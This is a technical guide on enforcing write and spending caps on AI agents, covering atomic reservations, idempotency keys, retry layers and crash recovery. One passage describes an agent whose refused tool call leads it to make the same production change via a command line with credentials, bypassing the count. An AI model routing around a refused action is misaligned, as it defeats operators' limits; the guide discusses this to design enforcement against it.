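If no call costs more than its reservation, and the reservations charged to the budget never exceed the cap, then total spending can't exceed the cap. This is the core of the proof in *Token Budgets*, which assumes that the input estimate is never too low, that the provider respects the output limit and reports charges truthfully, and that prices don't change during the session. In Khan's comparison, Agent Contracts also stayed within budget when the harness used its advance check.

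Counting each tool call at its average use doesn't guarantee that every session stays within budget. Talluri and colleagues prove that their agents together can't exceed the overall budget, but the proof assumes that every call uses a fixed amount. If the amount varies, the same argument limits only expected use.

Reserving the maximum ties up money that the call probably won't use. Khan's default estimator works from the length of the text in bytes, adds a safety margin, and reserves 4 to 6 times the actual cost. Over 5,190 calls the mean was 6.2 times and the median 2.5, so the ratio must have been much higher for some calls. An adaptive estimator lowered the median to about 2.1. Counting tokens with a tokenizer before each call cut the reservation to 1.0 to 1.1 times the cost, but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call. The tokenizer's accuracy presumably depends on the output limit being close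 to the length of the model's answer, since a tokenizer can't count an answer before it is written.

Settlement returns the unused part of a reservation, so a large reservation matters most near the cap and when calls run in parallel. If the cap is $5 and each call reserves 60 cents but costs 10, an agent that makes one call at a time can make 45 calls instead of 50, because it stops when less than 60 cents remains. An agent that runs calls in parallel can start only eight at once. In a live test with a five-cent cap, Khan's library served 22 tasks, refused 18 and left about a fifth of the budget unspent.

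The estimate misses some costs. Reasoning models produce hidden tokens before they answer, and Khan reports that providers bill for these tokens but don't cap them with the output limit. They can amount to 5 to 50 times the visible output. The proof therefore excludes reasoning models, which many agents use. Khan recommends setting the provider's own limit on reasoning tokens and adding the full cost of that limit to every reservation. For example, a limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens at $15 per million adds about 1.5 cents per call.

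Settlement can also fail if a user cancels a response while it is still arriving, because the final usage figure may never come. The counter should then keep the full reservation. Dollar figures can also be wrong. Anthropic's SDK computes costs from a built-in price table, and Anthropic tells developers not to base financial decisions on those figures.

Khan simulated a provider that reported too little use. When it reported half the true amount, 666 of 1,000 sessions exceeded the cap. When it reported a fifth, every session exceeded the cap, by 138% on average. Correcting the count against the true bill after every third call reduced the average overrun to 23%, but 593 sessions still went over. Few operators could check that often, since billing data can lag by a day. They could instead never refund a reservation, which removes the need to trust the provider's usage reports. But if each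 reservation were six times the actual cost, a $5 cap would buy only about 83 cents' worth of calls.

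## Make parallel calls reserve before they act

A cap is hardest to enforce when several calls arrive at once. Suppose the shop's agent has made 18 of its 20 writes, and the model asks for five more servers in a single response. The harness runs the five calls in parallel, and each one does the following:

1. It reads the count, finds 18, and passes the check because 18 is below 20.
2. It adds its server.
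3. It adds one to the 18 it read earlier and stores 19.

The agent has now made 23 writes, three over its cap, but the stored count is 19, so the next call will pass the check too.

*Position* (2026), a paper on concurrency in multi-agent systems, calls the error behind the wrong total a lost update, in which one write silently overwrites another. Most databases can prevent this by adding one to the stored number themselves, so the count would correctly end at 23. But the agent would still have made 23 writes, because all five calls passed the check before any of them changed the count. To prevent that, each call has to reserve its place in the count before it acts.

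### Reserve, act, settle

The remedy is to apply the rule S + R ≤ 20 in three steps:

1. Reserve. In one indivisible operation, the enforcement point checks for room and reserves one write, or refuses the call and changes nothing.
2. Act. Only a call with a reservation goes ahead.
3. Settle. The enforcement point updates S and R according to the outcome.

With 18 writes settled, two of the five calls get reservations, which brings S + R to 20. The other three are refused, no matter how close together the calls arrive.

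*Agent libOS* does more in the first step. Before any outside code runs, it checks the agent's permissions again, reserves the resources and records the intended action in a single database transaction. It then rechecks the permissions just before dispatch, in case something has changed. The record also helps after a crash, when a reservation may remain after the worker that made it is gone.

### The reservation in SQL and Redis

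In SQL, a single conditional update can make the reservation:

```sql
UPDATE session_caps
SET reserved = reserved + 1
WHERE session_id = 'checkout-fix'
  AND settled + reserved + 1 <= cap;
```

The database reports how many rows it changed. One row means the call has its reservation, and zero means it must not go ahead.

PostgreSQL's *Transaction Isolation* describes what happens when two workers run such an update at the same time under the default setting, Read Committed. Suppose one write is left and worker A's update reaches the row first. Worker B's update waits until A's transaction commits or rolls back. If A commits, PostgreSQL checks B's WHERE condition again on the updated row. The condition is now false, so B's update changes nothing. If A rolls back, B's update goes ahead and reserves the remaining write.

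Small changes to the code can break this guarantee. If the harness reads the count with a SELECT, adds one itself and stores the result, the race condition returns. Counting reservations in a separate table is also unsafe under Read Committed, because two workers could each count 19 rows and insert another. The total should therefore be kept in one row that every worker updates.

The harness must also commit the reservation before it acts. If it kept the transaction open during the write, other workers would wait, and a crash would roll back the reservation even if the new server already existed. At PostgreSQL's stricter isolation levels, B may get an error instead of a refusal. The harness can then retry the reservation, but it must not treat the error as permission to act.

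Redis, an in-memory database, can do the same with a short script in the Lua language:

```lua
local function field(name)
  return tonumber(redis.call('HGET', KEYS[1], name) or '0')
end

if field('settled') + field('reserved') + 1 > field('cap') then
  return 0
end
redis.call('HINCRBY', KEYS[1], 'reserved', 1)
return 1
```

According to Redis' *Scripting with Lua*, the server blocks all other activity while a script runs, so no other call can run between the check and the reservation. Sending the same commands in a pipeline would not be enough, because the server may run other clients' commands between them.

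*Scaling your API with rate limiters*, by the Stripe engineer ptarjan (2017), includes similar scripts, but they need changes before they can enforce a cap. If the stored count is missing, the request limiter sets the allowance to full. That does little harm when the allowance refills within seconds, but under a session cap it would restore all 20 writes. The script above keeps the cap in the same record as the count, so if the record disappears, the cap reads as zero and the script refuses every call.

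Stripe's example for limiting concurrent requests also stops counting any request older than 60 seconds, on the assumption that it got lost. A cap has to keep counting such requests because they may have changed something.

One reader asked whether running these scripts one at a time would limit an API to about 20,000 calls a second, but three workers sharing 20 writes will stay far below that rate.

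With either version, if the reply to the reservation request gets lost, the worker doesn't know whether it has a reservation, so it shouldn't act, even though this may waste a write.

### Locks and compare-and-swap

A lock gives the same protection if every worker takes it before reading the count and releases it after storing the reservation. Holding the lock until the action finishes would remove the need for a reservation, but then only one action subject to the limit could run at a time.

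In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran agents in parallel on ten workloads where the agents shared data or systems. With two-phase locking, each agent held its locks until it finished its whole task. This was only 1.04 times as fast as running the agents one after another, and there were 0.81 deadlocks per trial, in which agents waited for each other's locks.

They also tested optimistic control, which lets agents work freely, checks at the end whether anything they read has changed, and restarts them if it has. It was slower than running the agents one at a time (0.93 times the speed) and used 1.83 times as many tokens.

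Both methods did badly because an agent's task includes minutes of model inference. These results are a good reason not to lock a whole task, but they don't count against a brief lock on the counter, since a reservation usually takes milliseconds.

Compare-and-swap applies the optimistic method to a single number. A call reads 18, and the database then stores 19 only if the number is still 18. If another call has changed it, the swap fails and the call tries again. Valkey's *Transactions* describes a version in which a client watches a key and the server aborts the client's transaction if the key has changed.

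If the shop's five calls ran in step, all five would try to swap 18 for 19 and one would succeed. The other four would try to swap 19 for 20, and one would succeed. The last three would read 20 and stop. That makes nine attempts for two reservations, compared with five conditional updates, but the difference is trivial at this scale. The swap has to come before the action, because a failed swap can't undo an action that has already happened.

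Lyu and colleagues' own system lets agents act immediately, notifies them of conflicts and undoes writes that happened in the wrong order. It was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents in turn, with correctness within 5%. This approach wouldn't work for the shop's cap, because undoing a production write requires another production write.

Some actions need room under several caps. A rollback at the shop counts towards both the 20 writes and the limit of two rollbacks. The simplest solution is to keep both counts in one row and check them in the same update. If the counts have separate locks, every worker should take the locks in the same order, or two workers could each hold one and wait for the other.

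### Where the check has to sit

The model shouldn't keep the count, partly because models can be poor at managing a limited supply of tool calls. *AllocBench* (2026) tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on when to commit a limited budget. In an abstract version, every model waited more than 70% of the time for evidence that a case would recur. When the same problem involved tools, no model waited more than 12% of the time, and the models mentioned the budget only when it had nearly run out. The test measures planning rather than counting, but a model that rarely considers its budget is unlikely to enforce it reliably.

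A check in the harness can still miss some writes. Suppose the harness counts calls to a tool named `add_server`, but the workers also have a command line with production credentials. If the harness refuses a call, the model may add the server from the command line instead, and the count won't change. Capable agents try another route when a tool fails, so this can happen without malicious intent.

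*Agent libOS* avoids this by checking at the operation that touches the resource, not in the tool that wraps it. An agent can write its own tools, but they can reach the outside world only through the same checked operations. *Atomix* (2026), which adds transactions to agents' tool calls, similarly works with unmodified tools as long as all calls pass through its adapters.

The shop can get the same protection by giving production credentials only to the enforcement point. The operator also has to look for indirect routes to production, such as a repository that automatically deploys every change, a scheduled job that the agent can edit, or another agent with its own credentials.

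*R^3-Bench* (2026), a test of how models divide a budget among problems, instead checks whether each command counts. Once the budget is used up, it blocks further computing commands but still allows bookkeeping and final answers. Blocked commands don't count toward the budget. The shop should copy these rules, so that an agent with no writes left can still read logs and report what it has done. Classifying commands is riskier in production, though, because a single script that looks harmless could make ten changes.

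### When a batch doesn't fit

The shop has five parallel calls but only two writes left. If each call reserves separately, the first two to reach the counter go ahead. This is fine if the calls are for five interchangeable servers, but not if they are steps that depend on each other. If the agent is taking a server out of service, changing its settings and putting it back, stopping after two steps would leave the shop a server short.

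A first-come, first-served rule can also divide the allowance unevenly. In *Token Budgets*, Khan ran four subagents on one shared budget. Their total stayed within the cap, but they completed 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls.

When steps depend on each other, the harness can reserve the whole batch or nothing. In the SQL version, it would replace both 1s with 5, and the update would then fail because 18 + 5 is more than 20. The two remaining writes stay available for a smaller batch. This works only if the model or the tool specifies which calls belong together.

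The harness can also ask a person when the choice matters and the delay is acceptable. But another worker may use the remaining writes while the person is deciding. *Agent libOS* handles this kind of change by rechecking the original request after approval instead of treating approval alone as permission. The harness could instead reserve the two writes before asking, but then no other worker could use them until the person answered.

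A reasonable default for the shop is to admit independent calls in the order the model listed them and to treat dependent calls as a single batch. Either way, the harness should report to the model which calls it refused and how many writes remain. Otherwise the model may proceed as if all five servers exist, or resend the whole batch.

### Khan's delegation experiment

Khan tested the race with three subagents that shared a budget and called Claude Haiku 4.5 at the same time. The unprotected version checked the budget before each model call and recorded the cost afterwards. It used asyncio, Python's standard library for running several tasks in one thread, which switches tasks whenever one has to wait. While one subagent waited for the model, the others checked the same unchanged budget.

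The budget was 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent. A call cost 23 units, so three calls cost 69. The protected versions reserved 31 units per call. Khan ran each version 30 times:

| Version | Budget | Calls admitted | Average spending | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, unprotected | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Python, locked reservation | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
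| Rust, budget split three ways | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, budget split three ways | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, locked reservation | 60 | 1 of 3 | 1 | 0 of 30 |

All three protected designs, one of them tested at two budgets, stayed within the cap, but only the locked Python version both did some work and prevented an overrun that would otherwise have happened. The other zeros in the last column are weaker evidence. The split budget of 60 gave each subagent 20 units, less than the 31 it had to reserve, so no calls went ahead. With a budget of 100, even the unprotected version would have stayed within the cap. The locked Rust version had a shorter prompt that used one unit per call, so it couldn't have exceeded the cap either.

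That is still enough to show that the fix works, because the mechanism is simple and the locked Rust version admitted one call, as expected. The 30 repetitions add little evidence because they were nearly identical, as were those in Khan's framework tests.

Khan also varied the budget, and the unprotected version overspent only when the three calls together cost more than the whole budget. A developer who tested it only with a budget large enough for all three calls would not see the bug.

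### What Rust's compiler can catch

In the programming language Rust, every value has one owner. When a program passes a value to a function, ownership usually moves with it, and the compiler rejects any later use of the old variable. Khan's library applies this rule to budgets. A program can't copy a budget, and spending or splitting one uses up the original and returns a new one. Types whose values a program can use at most once are called affine types.

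Khan translated the racy Python pattern into Rust in three ways: giving two subagents the same budget, copying the budget, and using the original budget after splitting it. The compiler rejected all three, so a Rust developer who uses this library gets an error before the program can run, whereas a Python developer has to remember to use the lock.

The types don't make the cap any stronger. The library still checks each reservation against the remaining budget at runtime, as a correctly locked counter does. Rust would also compile a plain integer counter with the same race condition, so the protection depends on every call using Khan's budget type.

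The protection also works only within a single process. The shop's workers A, B and C are separate processes, and the compiler can't stop each of them from starting with its own budget of 20. They need a shared counter whatever language they use. Khan sketches a service that would grant reservations to several processes, but the library doesn't include a production-ready one. Since most of the catalogued incidents involve Python frameworks, few existing agents could adopt the types without a rewrite.

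### The same race outside the counter

A correct count doesn't stop an agent from acting on other outdated information. Suppose the shop is running release 42, and worker B decides to roll back by one release. Before B acts, an engineer rolls the shop back to release 41. B's rollback then takes it to release 40, although B had a valid reservation. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

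Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for such flaws in 66 agent tasks that needed at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, a later call relied on something an earlier call had read, which could have changed in between. The researchers labelled the tasks by hand and counted opportunities for attack rather than successful attacks.

The most effective defence tested combined a check and the action that depended on it into one tool, so both ran without another model step between them. This cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. Rewriting the user's prompt to discourage risky plans did little, reducing vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. With all the defences together, the share of runs containing a flaw fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight tasks to five.

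A spending limit can fail in the same way if the agent enforces it by reading the price before it buys. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source browser agents. In one test, the agent was told to buy a ticket only if it cost $600 or less, and the price rose from $500 to $700 after the agent had looked. All ten agents acted on outdated information in at least one type of test. Checking the page again just before each action shortened the gap between checking and acting from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second, but couldn't close it, because a browser can't freeze a page while the agent acts.

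The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) found only these two papers on this problem. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) points out that current agent benchmarks don't test what happens when agents compete over shared data.

Accidents of this kind can happen without an attacker or a badly behaved agent. Lyu and colleagues describe two agents working on the same cluster of servers. One was replacing a faulty software image, and the other was copying a service's current image for a trial release. The second agent copied the faulty image just before the first replaced it. Both reported success, but the trial release was set to use the faulty image.

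The harness can prevent this by attaching the condition to the action, if the receiving service allows it. B would ask the checkout system to switch to release 41 only if it is still running release 42, instead of asking it to roll back one release. The checkout system would check and switch in a single step, called a compare-and-swap, so no other change could happen in between. A purchase can work similarly if the seller accepts a maximum price with the order.

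## Count a retried action once

Counting every attempt keeps the shop's agent within its cap, but retries after a few timeouts could use up much of its 20-write allowance. The enforcement point can count a request and its retry as one write only if they can't both take effect. An idempotency key ensures this when the receiving service supports it. The harness sends the same identifier with every attempt, and the service acts on at most one attempt.

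### What the key does

Suppose the checkout system supports keys:

1. A's harness creates a random key, `k-7f3a`, and saves it with the details of the request.
2. It sends the request with the key.
3. The checkout system has no record of `k-7f3a`, so it adds the server and stores the key with its reply.
4. The network drops the reply, and the harness times out.
5. The harness sends the same request again, with the same key.
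6. The checkout system finds the key and returns the stored reply without adding a second server.

The key also works for a late commit, when the retry arrives before the delayed original. Both carry `k-7f3a`, so the checkout system ignores the original. The service must store the key in the same transaction as the change. Otherwise it could crash after adding the server but before saving the key, and the retry would add a second server.

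Many payment companies already accept such keys under various names. Jena, Dalal and Tishkin (2026), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, propose a standard version for web services, which was still a draft in October 2026. It recommends these responses:

| What the service receives | What it should do |
|---|---|
| A new key | Process the request normally |
| A known key, after the original request has finished | Return a reply consistent with the finished request |
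| A known key, while the original is still running | Return a conflict error (409), so that the client waits and retries |
| A known key with changed parameters | Return an error (422) |
| No key, where the service requires one | Return an error (400) |
| An expired key | Follow the service's own policy, which it must publish |

A service can detect changed parameters by storing a fingerprint of the request, such as a checksum. Ad Context Protocol's *Module adcp.server.idempotency* describes software that stores the reply, an expiry time and a hash of the request. It indexes them by both the caller's identity and the key, so one customer can't get another's reply by guessing a key.

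Agents need the parameter check because a model may revise its request after a timeout. If it changes "add one server" to "add two", returning the reply to the first request would be misleading. Using a new key isn't automatically safe either. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* advises clients to confirm that the original operation failed and is no longer running before they send a corrected one under a new key.

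Expiry periods vary. Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* gives a window of 30 minutes. Stripe keeps keys for at least 24 hours in version 1 of its API and uses a 30-day window in version 2. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, once Stripe has deleted a version 1 key, it treats a request with that key as new. An agent that retries a payment after waiting over a weekend for someone's approval could therefore make the payment twice, even with the correct key. The harness should save the time of the first attempt and stop retrying before the key can expire. If the request is still unresolved at that point, Stripe tells clients to find out what happened instead of retrying with the old key or a new one.

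Retrying with the same idempotency key doesn't always show whether the action succeeded. Version 1 of Stripe's API stores server errors, so a retry after a 500 error returns the same error, even though the payment may have gone through. The key prevents a second payment, but the harness still has to keep the reservation. Version 2 tries to complete the failed work when a client retries.

### Save the key and the reservation together

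The checkout system's record prevents a second server. To avoid charging the cap twice, the enforcement point needs a record of its own. It can add a row for each intended action to the database that holds the count, with a rule that no two rows in a session may have the same key:

```sql
BEGIN;

INSERT INTO actions (session_id, action_key, fingerprint, state)
VALUES ('checkout-fix', 'k-7f3a', 'a41f09', 'reserved')
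ON CONFLICT (session_id, action_key) DO NOTHING;

-- Continue only if the INSERT added a row.
UPDATE session_caps
SET reserved = reserved + 1
WHERE session_id = 'checkout-fix'
  AND settled + reserved + 1 <= cap;

-- If the UPDATE changed no row, use ROLLBACK instead.
COMMIT;
```

On the first attempt, the INSERT adds a row and the UPDATE reserves a write. On a retry, the INSERT adds nothing, so the enforcement point skips the UPDATE and reads the saved row. If the fingerprint doesn't match, it rejects the call. If the write has already settled, it returns the saved result. If the write is still reserved, it sends the request again with the same key, without reserving another write.

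Saving the key and reserving the write have to happen in one transaction. If the enforcement point saved the key first and crashed before reserving a write, the retry would find the key and go ahead without reserving one. If it reserved first and crashed before saving the key, the retry would reserve a second write.

This record also helps when the reply to the reservation request gets lost. The worker can run the same transaction again and get the same reservation, instead of giving up and perhaps wasting a write.

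Settlement needs similar protection, because two replies may arrive for one action. In one transaction, the enforcement point should check that the state is still `reserved`, and only then change it to `settled` and adjust the counts.

Attempts can share a reservation only if the service honours the key. Some services accept a key but ignore it, so the operator should check each tool's documentation and, ideally, test the tool by sending the same request twice. If a tool ignores keys, each retry needs its own row and reservation because it may make a second change.

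### Why checking first is not enough

Without a key, the agent has to work out whether its first request succeeded. Li tested this with LIMBO, a benchmark that simulates six services, including billing, email and deployment, and keeps a hidden ledger of every change that takes effect. The study covers 25,930 episodes with nine models, run in a minimal harness and three production ones (GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI).

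LIMBO injects twelve kinds of fault. Four are timeouts: the request never takes effect, the reply gets lost, the request takes effect 90 seconds after the agent sends it, or it takes effect after a random delay of 40 seconds to two hours. Two are server errors, and the write goes through in only one of them. Another fault stops a batch halfway, and another makes the network deliver a request twice while the agent sees an ordinary success. The other four are clear failures, such as a rate limit or an outage.

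The six frontier models' duplicate rates were 0.5% after a lost acknowledgement, 56% under late commits and 74% when the network delivered the request twice. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest rate under late commits, 25%, but did no better than the others on double delivery, which produced no error for it to react to. Across these two faults, the tool's interface design accounted for 81% of the explained variation in duplicates and the choice of model for 8%.

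In the original setup, only billing and one social platform accepted keys. Li then offered keys on every write that wasn't already safe to repeat and changed nothing else. Agents attached them in 98% of episodes with a fault, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. These are the results for four models, one of them noticeably weaker than the rest:

| Fault | Duplicates with keys on few writes | Duplicates with keys on every write |
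|---|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 9% | 4% |
| Server error, but the write took effect | 21% | 6% |
| Late commit | 61% | 9% |
| Batch stopped halfway | 25% | 0% |
| Request delivered twice | 74% | 7% |

Double delivery can push the agent past its cap of 20 writes, because the harness sends and counts one request but two servers join the pool. A late commit doesn't have this effect, because the harness sends two requests and can count both. No counter on the shop's side can prevent double delivery from exceeding the cap, so the cap is strict only for services that honour keys or can't process a request twice.

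Li also proves that no amount of checking can solve the late-commit problem. Suppose a write without key support times out. The request may have been lost, or it may still take effect after a delay. An agent that always finishes the task within ten minutes when the request was lost must resend it within that time. If the delay is longer than ten minutes, the agent can't tell the two cases apart before it resends, so it also resends when the original is only delayed, and the write happens twice.

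The proof covers any policy based on what the agent can observe, so it would apply to a smarter model too. An agent can avoid the duplicate by never resending, but then the task stays unfinished whenever the request was lost.

If an agent knows that a request can't take effect more than Δ seconds after it's sent, and that a change takes up to λ seconds to become visible, it can wait Δ + λ seconds and then check whether the request took effect. Few services publish such limits.

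Li's second proposition is that keys are enough to make an agent act exactly once, if it keeps resending with the same key until it gets an acknowledgement. All the copies share a key, so at most one takes effect, and the agent doesn't stop until one has. The proposition assumes that the service acts on each key at most once, returns the original outcome for repeats and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. Real services meet these assumptions only in part, since keys expire and some services store errors.

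### What waiting costs

To measure the cost of waiting, Li had the harness hold back each retry for a set time and then check whether the original had gone through. An episode counts as a success if the agent finished the task without any duplicates. The times are simulated minutes per episode for the random delay:

| Policy | Success, 90-second delay | Success, random delay | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
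| Wait 1 minute, then check | 43% | 42% | 2.9 |
| Wait 2 minutes, then check | 99% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99% | 67% | 6.1 |
| Wait 15 minutes, then check | Not tested | 71% | 14.3 |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 |
| Keys on every write, used by the agent | 91% | 92% | 0.9 |
| Keys on every write, attached by the harness | 93% | 94% | 1.5 |

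When the delay was always 90 seconds, waiting two minutes worked better than keys, so waiting is a good choice where the service guarantees a short limit on delays. When the delay was random, even an hour's wait did worse than keys. Li chose the range of delays, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about real services, but any wait fails when a request takes longer than the wait.

Agents that chose their own waiting time did badly. When the original write committed late, all 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending it created a duplicate. Nearly all of them were using services where changes take time to appear, and they waited long enough for a completed write to appear but not for a pending one to complete.

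Frontier models duplicated 13% of the writes they had no way to check, compared with around 30% of the writes that they could look up but that had no key. Without a lookup, they usually asked the simulated on-call operator for help. Li also found that GPT-6 Sol became less likely to ask for help when the harness announced that it would check before any retry, and the model's duplicate rate under late commits rose from 50% to 71%.

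*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) reports a larger benefit from checking. At the highest fault level tested, a wrapper that checked before each retry cut the share of runs with duplicates from over 70% to 20%. But the comparison agent was instructed to retry without checking, which the frontier models Li tested rarely did unprompted.

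### Who should make the key

The remaining duplicates in Li's tests came from how the agents used keys. Agents resent late-committing writes with their original keys 432 times, and none of these retries created a duplicate. In 56 other cases the agent had sent its first attempt without a key, and 68% of those retries created a duplicate. In two cases the agent changed the key, for example by adding `-retry1`, and both retries created duplicates because the service treats a changed key as a new action.

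Small differences in wording can also affect which key a model picks. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested models that had a valid key to reuse but also saw an extra one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in only 10 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the extra one a "Candidate recovery key", but in 39 of 40 when the prompt called it an "Alternative key string". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time, but an operator shouldn't have to rely on the model to pick the right key.

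The harness should therefore make the key, and it has to avoid the same mistake. Mansoor and colleagues compute theirs like this:

key = hash(agent ID, action type, parameters, time bucket)

A time bucket is a rounded time, such as the current five-minute interval. Their algorithm computes the key once and reuses it for each retry, which is safe. If a harness recomputed the key instead, a request sent at 10:04 and its retry at 10:06 would get different keys with five-minute buckets. The agent ID could also change if a new process took over from a crashed worker.

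Leaving the time out of the key can cause the opposite error, where a new action is treated as a retry. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for business software, builds the key from selected input fields, and by default the tool returns the stored result for any repeat within 24 hours. If the shop's agent added a server at noon and needed an identical one at three, the tool would return the noon result without adding another server. Keys based on content can also change when they shouldn't, because a model may reword an email before sending it again.

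A random key avoids these problems, as long as the harness creates it when the model first requests the action, saves it before sending anything and reuses the saved key for every retry. The key then identifies one intended action, regardless of the action's content or the number of attempts.

The harness still has to recognise a retry when the model repeats a request as a new tool call. A reasonable rule is to treat an identical call as a retry while the outcome of the earlier call is uncertain, and as a new action once that outcome is known. An agent that needs a second server would then have to ask again after the first one is confirmed, which takes an extra turn but does no harm. Five identical calls in one response are five separate actions, so each gets its own key.

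### Retry layers multiply

An agent's tool call often passes through several layers of software that each retry on their own. If the layers allow r₁, r₂ and r₃ retries, the worst case is:

total attempts = (1 + r₁) × (1 + r₂) × (1 + r₃)

Suppose the client library retries twice, the harness retries the library call twice, and the model calls the action two more times. An attempt to create one server can then lead to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests. If all 27 took effect, the agent would exceed its cap of 20, but an enforcement point above both retry loops would count only three writes.

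Keys made by the client library only partly help. Stripe's libraries can generate a key and reuse it for their own retries, but an application that makes a separate library call, or restarts, has to supply a saved key itself. In the example, the harness and the model together cause nine library calls, so the 27 requests would carry nine different keys and could add nine servers. If all 27 requests carried a single key made above all the layers, they could add only one server.

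Without keys, hidden retries can duplicate actions. When Li added a client layer that silently repeated failed requests up to three times, the share of episodes in which agents acted exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The models could not check first because the duplicate already existed by the time they saw a result. The simplest rule for the shop is to turn off retries in every layer except the enforcement point.

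### What the Model Context Protocol offers

Many agents call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside software. MCP has no standard field for an idempotency key, and in late November 2026 its list of accepted and final changes included none that would add one.

MCP has `idempotentHint`, a label that a tool's developer can set to true if repeating a call with the same arguments is safe. It defaults to false. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), clients must not trust such labels unless they trust the server, and the labels don't enforce anything. A harness could use the hint to decide whether to retry, but a cap shouldn't depend on it.

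Even a developer acting in good faith can get the label wrong. Munjal describes, in slides for an MCP developer summit, a tool called `ensure_user` that looked safe to repeat but replaced the user's API key on every call. Three retries locked out three integrations. An idempotent tool can also cause trouble if a request arrives late. Setting the checkout pool to seven servers twice is harmless, but if the original request is delayed and arrives after another worker has set the pool to nine, it removes two servers.

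MCP gives each request an ID, but this can't serve as the key because a client whose response stream breaks must send the call again with a new ID, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). The server must treat the broken stream as a cancellation, but Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* only recommends that the server stop work as soon as practical, so the original call may still take effect.

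For now, a tool's developer can add the key as an ordinary argument, which the harness can fill in without involving the model. Li recommends making this argument standard, along with a way to look up the status of every write and a published limit on how late a request can take effect.

### When an agent asks for the same permission twice

Some systems require a single-use token for each risky action. This prevents repeats only if the agent can't get another token. Suppose the operator approves one rollback. The agent uses its token and the rollback succeeds, but the reply gets lost. The agent requests another token, and the issuer provides one because its records show only that the old token was spent. The agent then uses the new token to roll back a second time on the same approval.

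In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave models from three families 282 high-risk actions with four kinds of uncertain outcome, for 10,152 runs in total. The agent proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8% of runs. The rate was 58% after a lost acknowledgement, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result and 24% after a delegation or restart.

These are repeated proposals, and some may have been sensible attempts to finish an action that had failed. They still show that an issuer should expect repeat requests often. Xu and colleagues' solution, CapLease, attaches the permission to the approved action instead of the token. For an approval that covers one action, it works as follows:

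1. Issue. CapLease creates a record for the combination of this action and this approval. The database allows only one such record, so a repeat request returns the existing one.
2. Prepare. Just before the action, a conditional update changes the record from "issued" to "prepared". If several workers try at once, only one succeeds. CapLease also derives an idempotency key from the record's ID, the slot number and the tool's name.
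3. Commit. The worker calls the tool with that key. The tool returns a receipt containing the key, and CapLease marks the action as committed.

If a worker crashes after step 2, its replacement finds the prepared record and calls the tool again with the same key. An approval for five servers would have five slots, each with its own key.

This is close to reserving and settling a write, with approval as an extra condition. In the tests, CapLease blocked every repeat, while ordinary single-use tokens allowed a fresh token for every repeat request, as their designs imply. A plain server-side ledger with the same records did just as well as CapLease. This result is more informative because it shows that the protection comes from the stored state, so an operator doesn't need a special token format.

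CapLease relies on the receiving tool to recognise repeated keys and avoid duplicate effects. Xu and colleagues killed and restarted processes in 12,000 test runs and found no duplicates when the tool did this. When it didn't, actions that took effect before the receipt arrived could happen twice. CapLease could still limit how many actions it admitted, but not what the tool did with a repeated call.

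It also has to recognise when two requests mean the same thing. At the shop, "roll back one release" and "deploy release 41" could be the same action. In a test with 324 pairs of equivalent calls, the check initially treated 13.9% of the pairs as different actions. Rules written for each tool reduced this to 0.9% without matching any actions that were different. If the harness asks the operator to approve a retry as though it were a new action, a second approval creates a second permission, so the request should make clear that the first attempt may have worked.

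### Two keys and one write left

A key stops one action from happening twice, but it doesn't limit how many different actions an agent can take. Suppose the shop's agent has made 19 writes:

1. Worker A asks for a new server with the key `k-a1`.
2. Worker B asks for a configuration change with the key `k-b1`.
3. The checkout system has seen neither key, so it carries out both requests, for a total of 21 writes.

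Both keys worked as intended, since neither action happened twice. The checkout system has no record of the cap, so an action that would exceed it has to be refused when a worker tries to reserve it against a count that both workers share.

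## Recover after a crash without refunding what may have happened

A reservation stays in the database after the worker that made it crashes, so recovery code has to decide whether to return the reserved write to the agent's allowance. Returning it is dangerous if the action has already happened or could still happen, because the agent could then use the allowance for one write to make two. Never returning it is safe, but each crash could then reduce the agent's remaining allowance.

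### What a crash leaves behind

In the shop's first crash, worker B rolled the checkout back by one release and died before recording it. Suppose B now has to go through an enforcement point that reserves first. Zhu and Wang add another record between reserving and sending, which marks the request as possibly on its way. For the rollback, the full order is:

1. Reserve. The enforcement point saves the action, its key and its reservation in one transaction, with the state `reserved`.
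2. Mark. It changes the state to `sent` and commits the change.
3. Send. It sends the request.
4. Effect. The checkout system rolls back.
5. Reply. The checkout system reports success.
6. Settle. The enforcement point changes the state to `settled` and counts the write as used.

A crash can come between any two of these steps:

| When the process dies | Saved state | Has the rollback happened? | What recovery may do |
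|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reservation commits | None | No | Start again |
| After reserving, before marking | `reserved` | No | Cancel the action and return the write |
| After marking, before sending | `sent` | No | Keep the reservation and find out what happened |
| After sending, before the effect | `sent` | Not yet | Keep the reservation and find out what happened |
| After the effect, before the reply | `sent` | Yes | Keep the reservation and find out what happened |
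| After the reply, before settling | `sent` | Yes | Keep the reservation and find out what happened |
| After settling | `settled` | Yes | Return the saved result |

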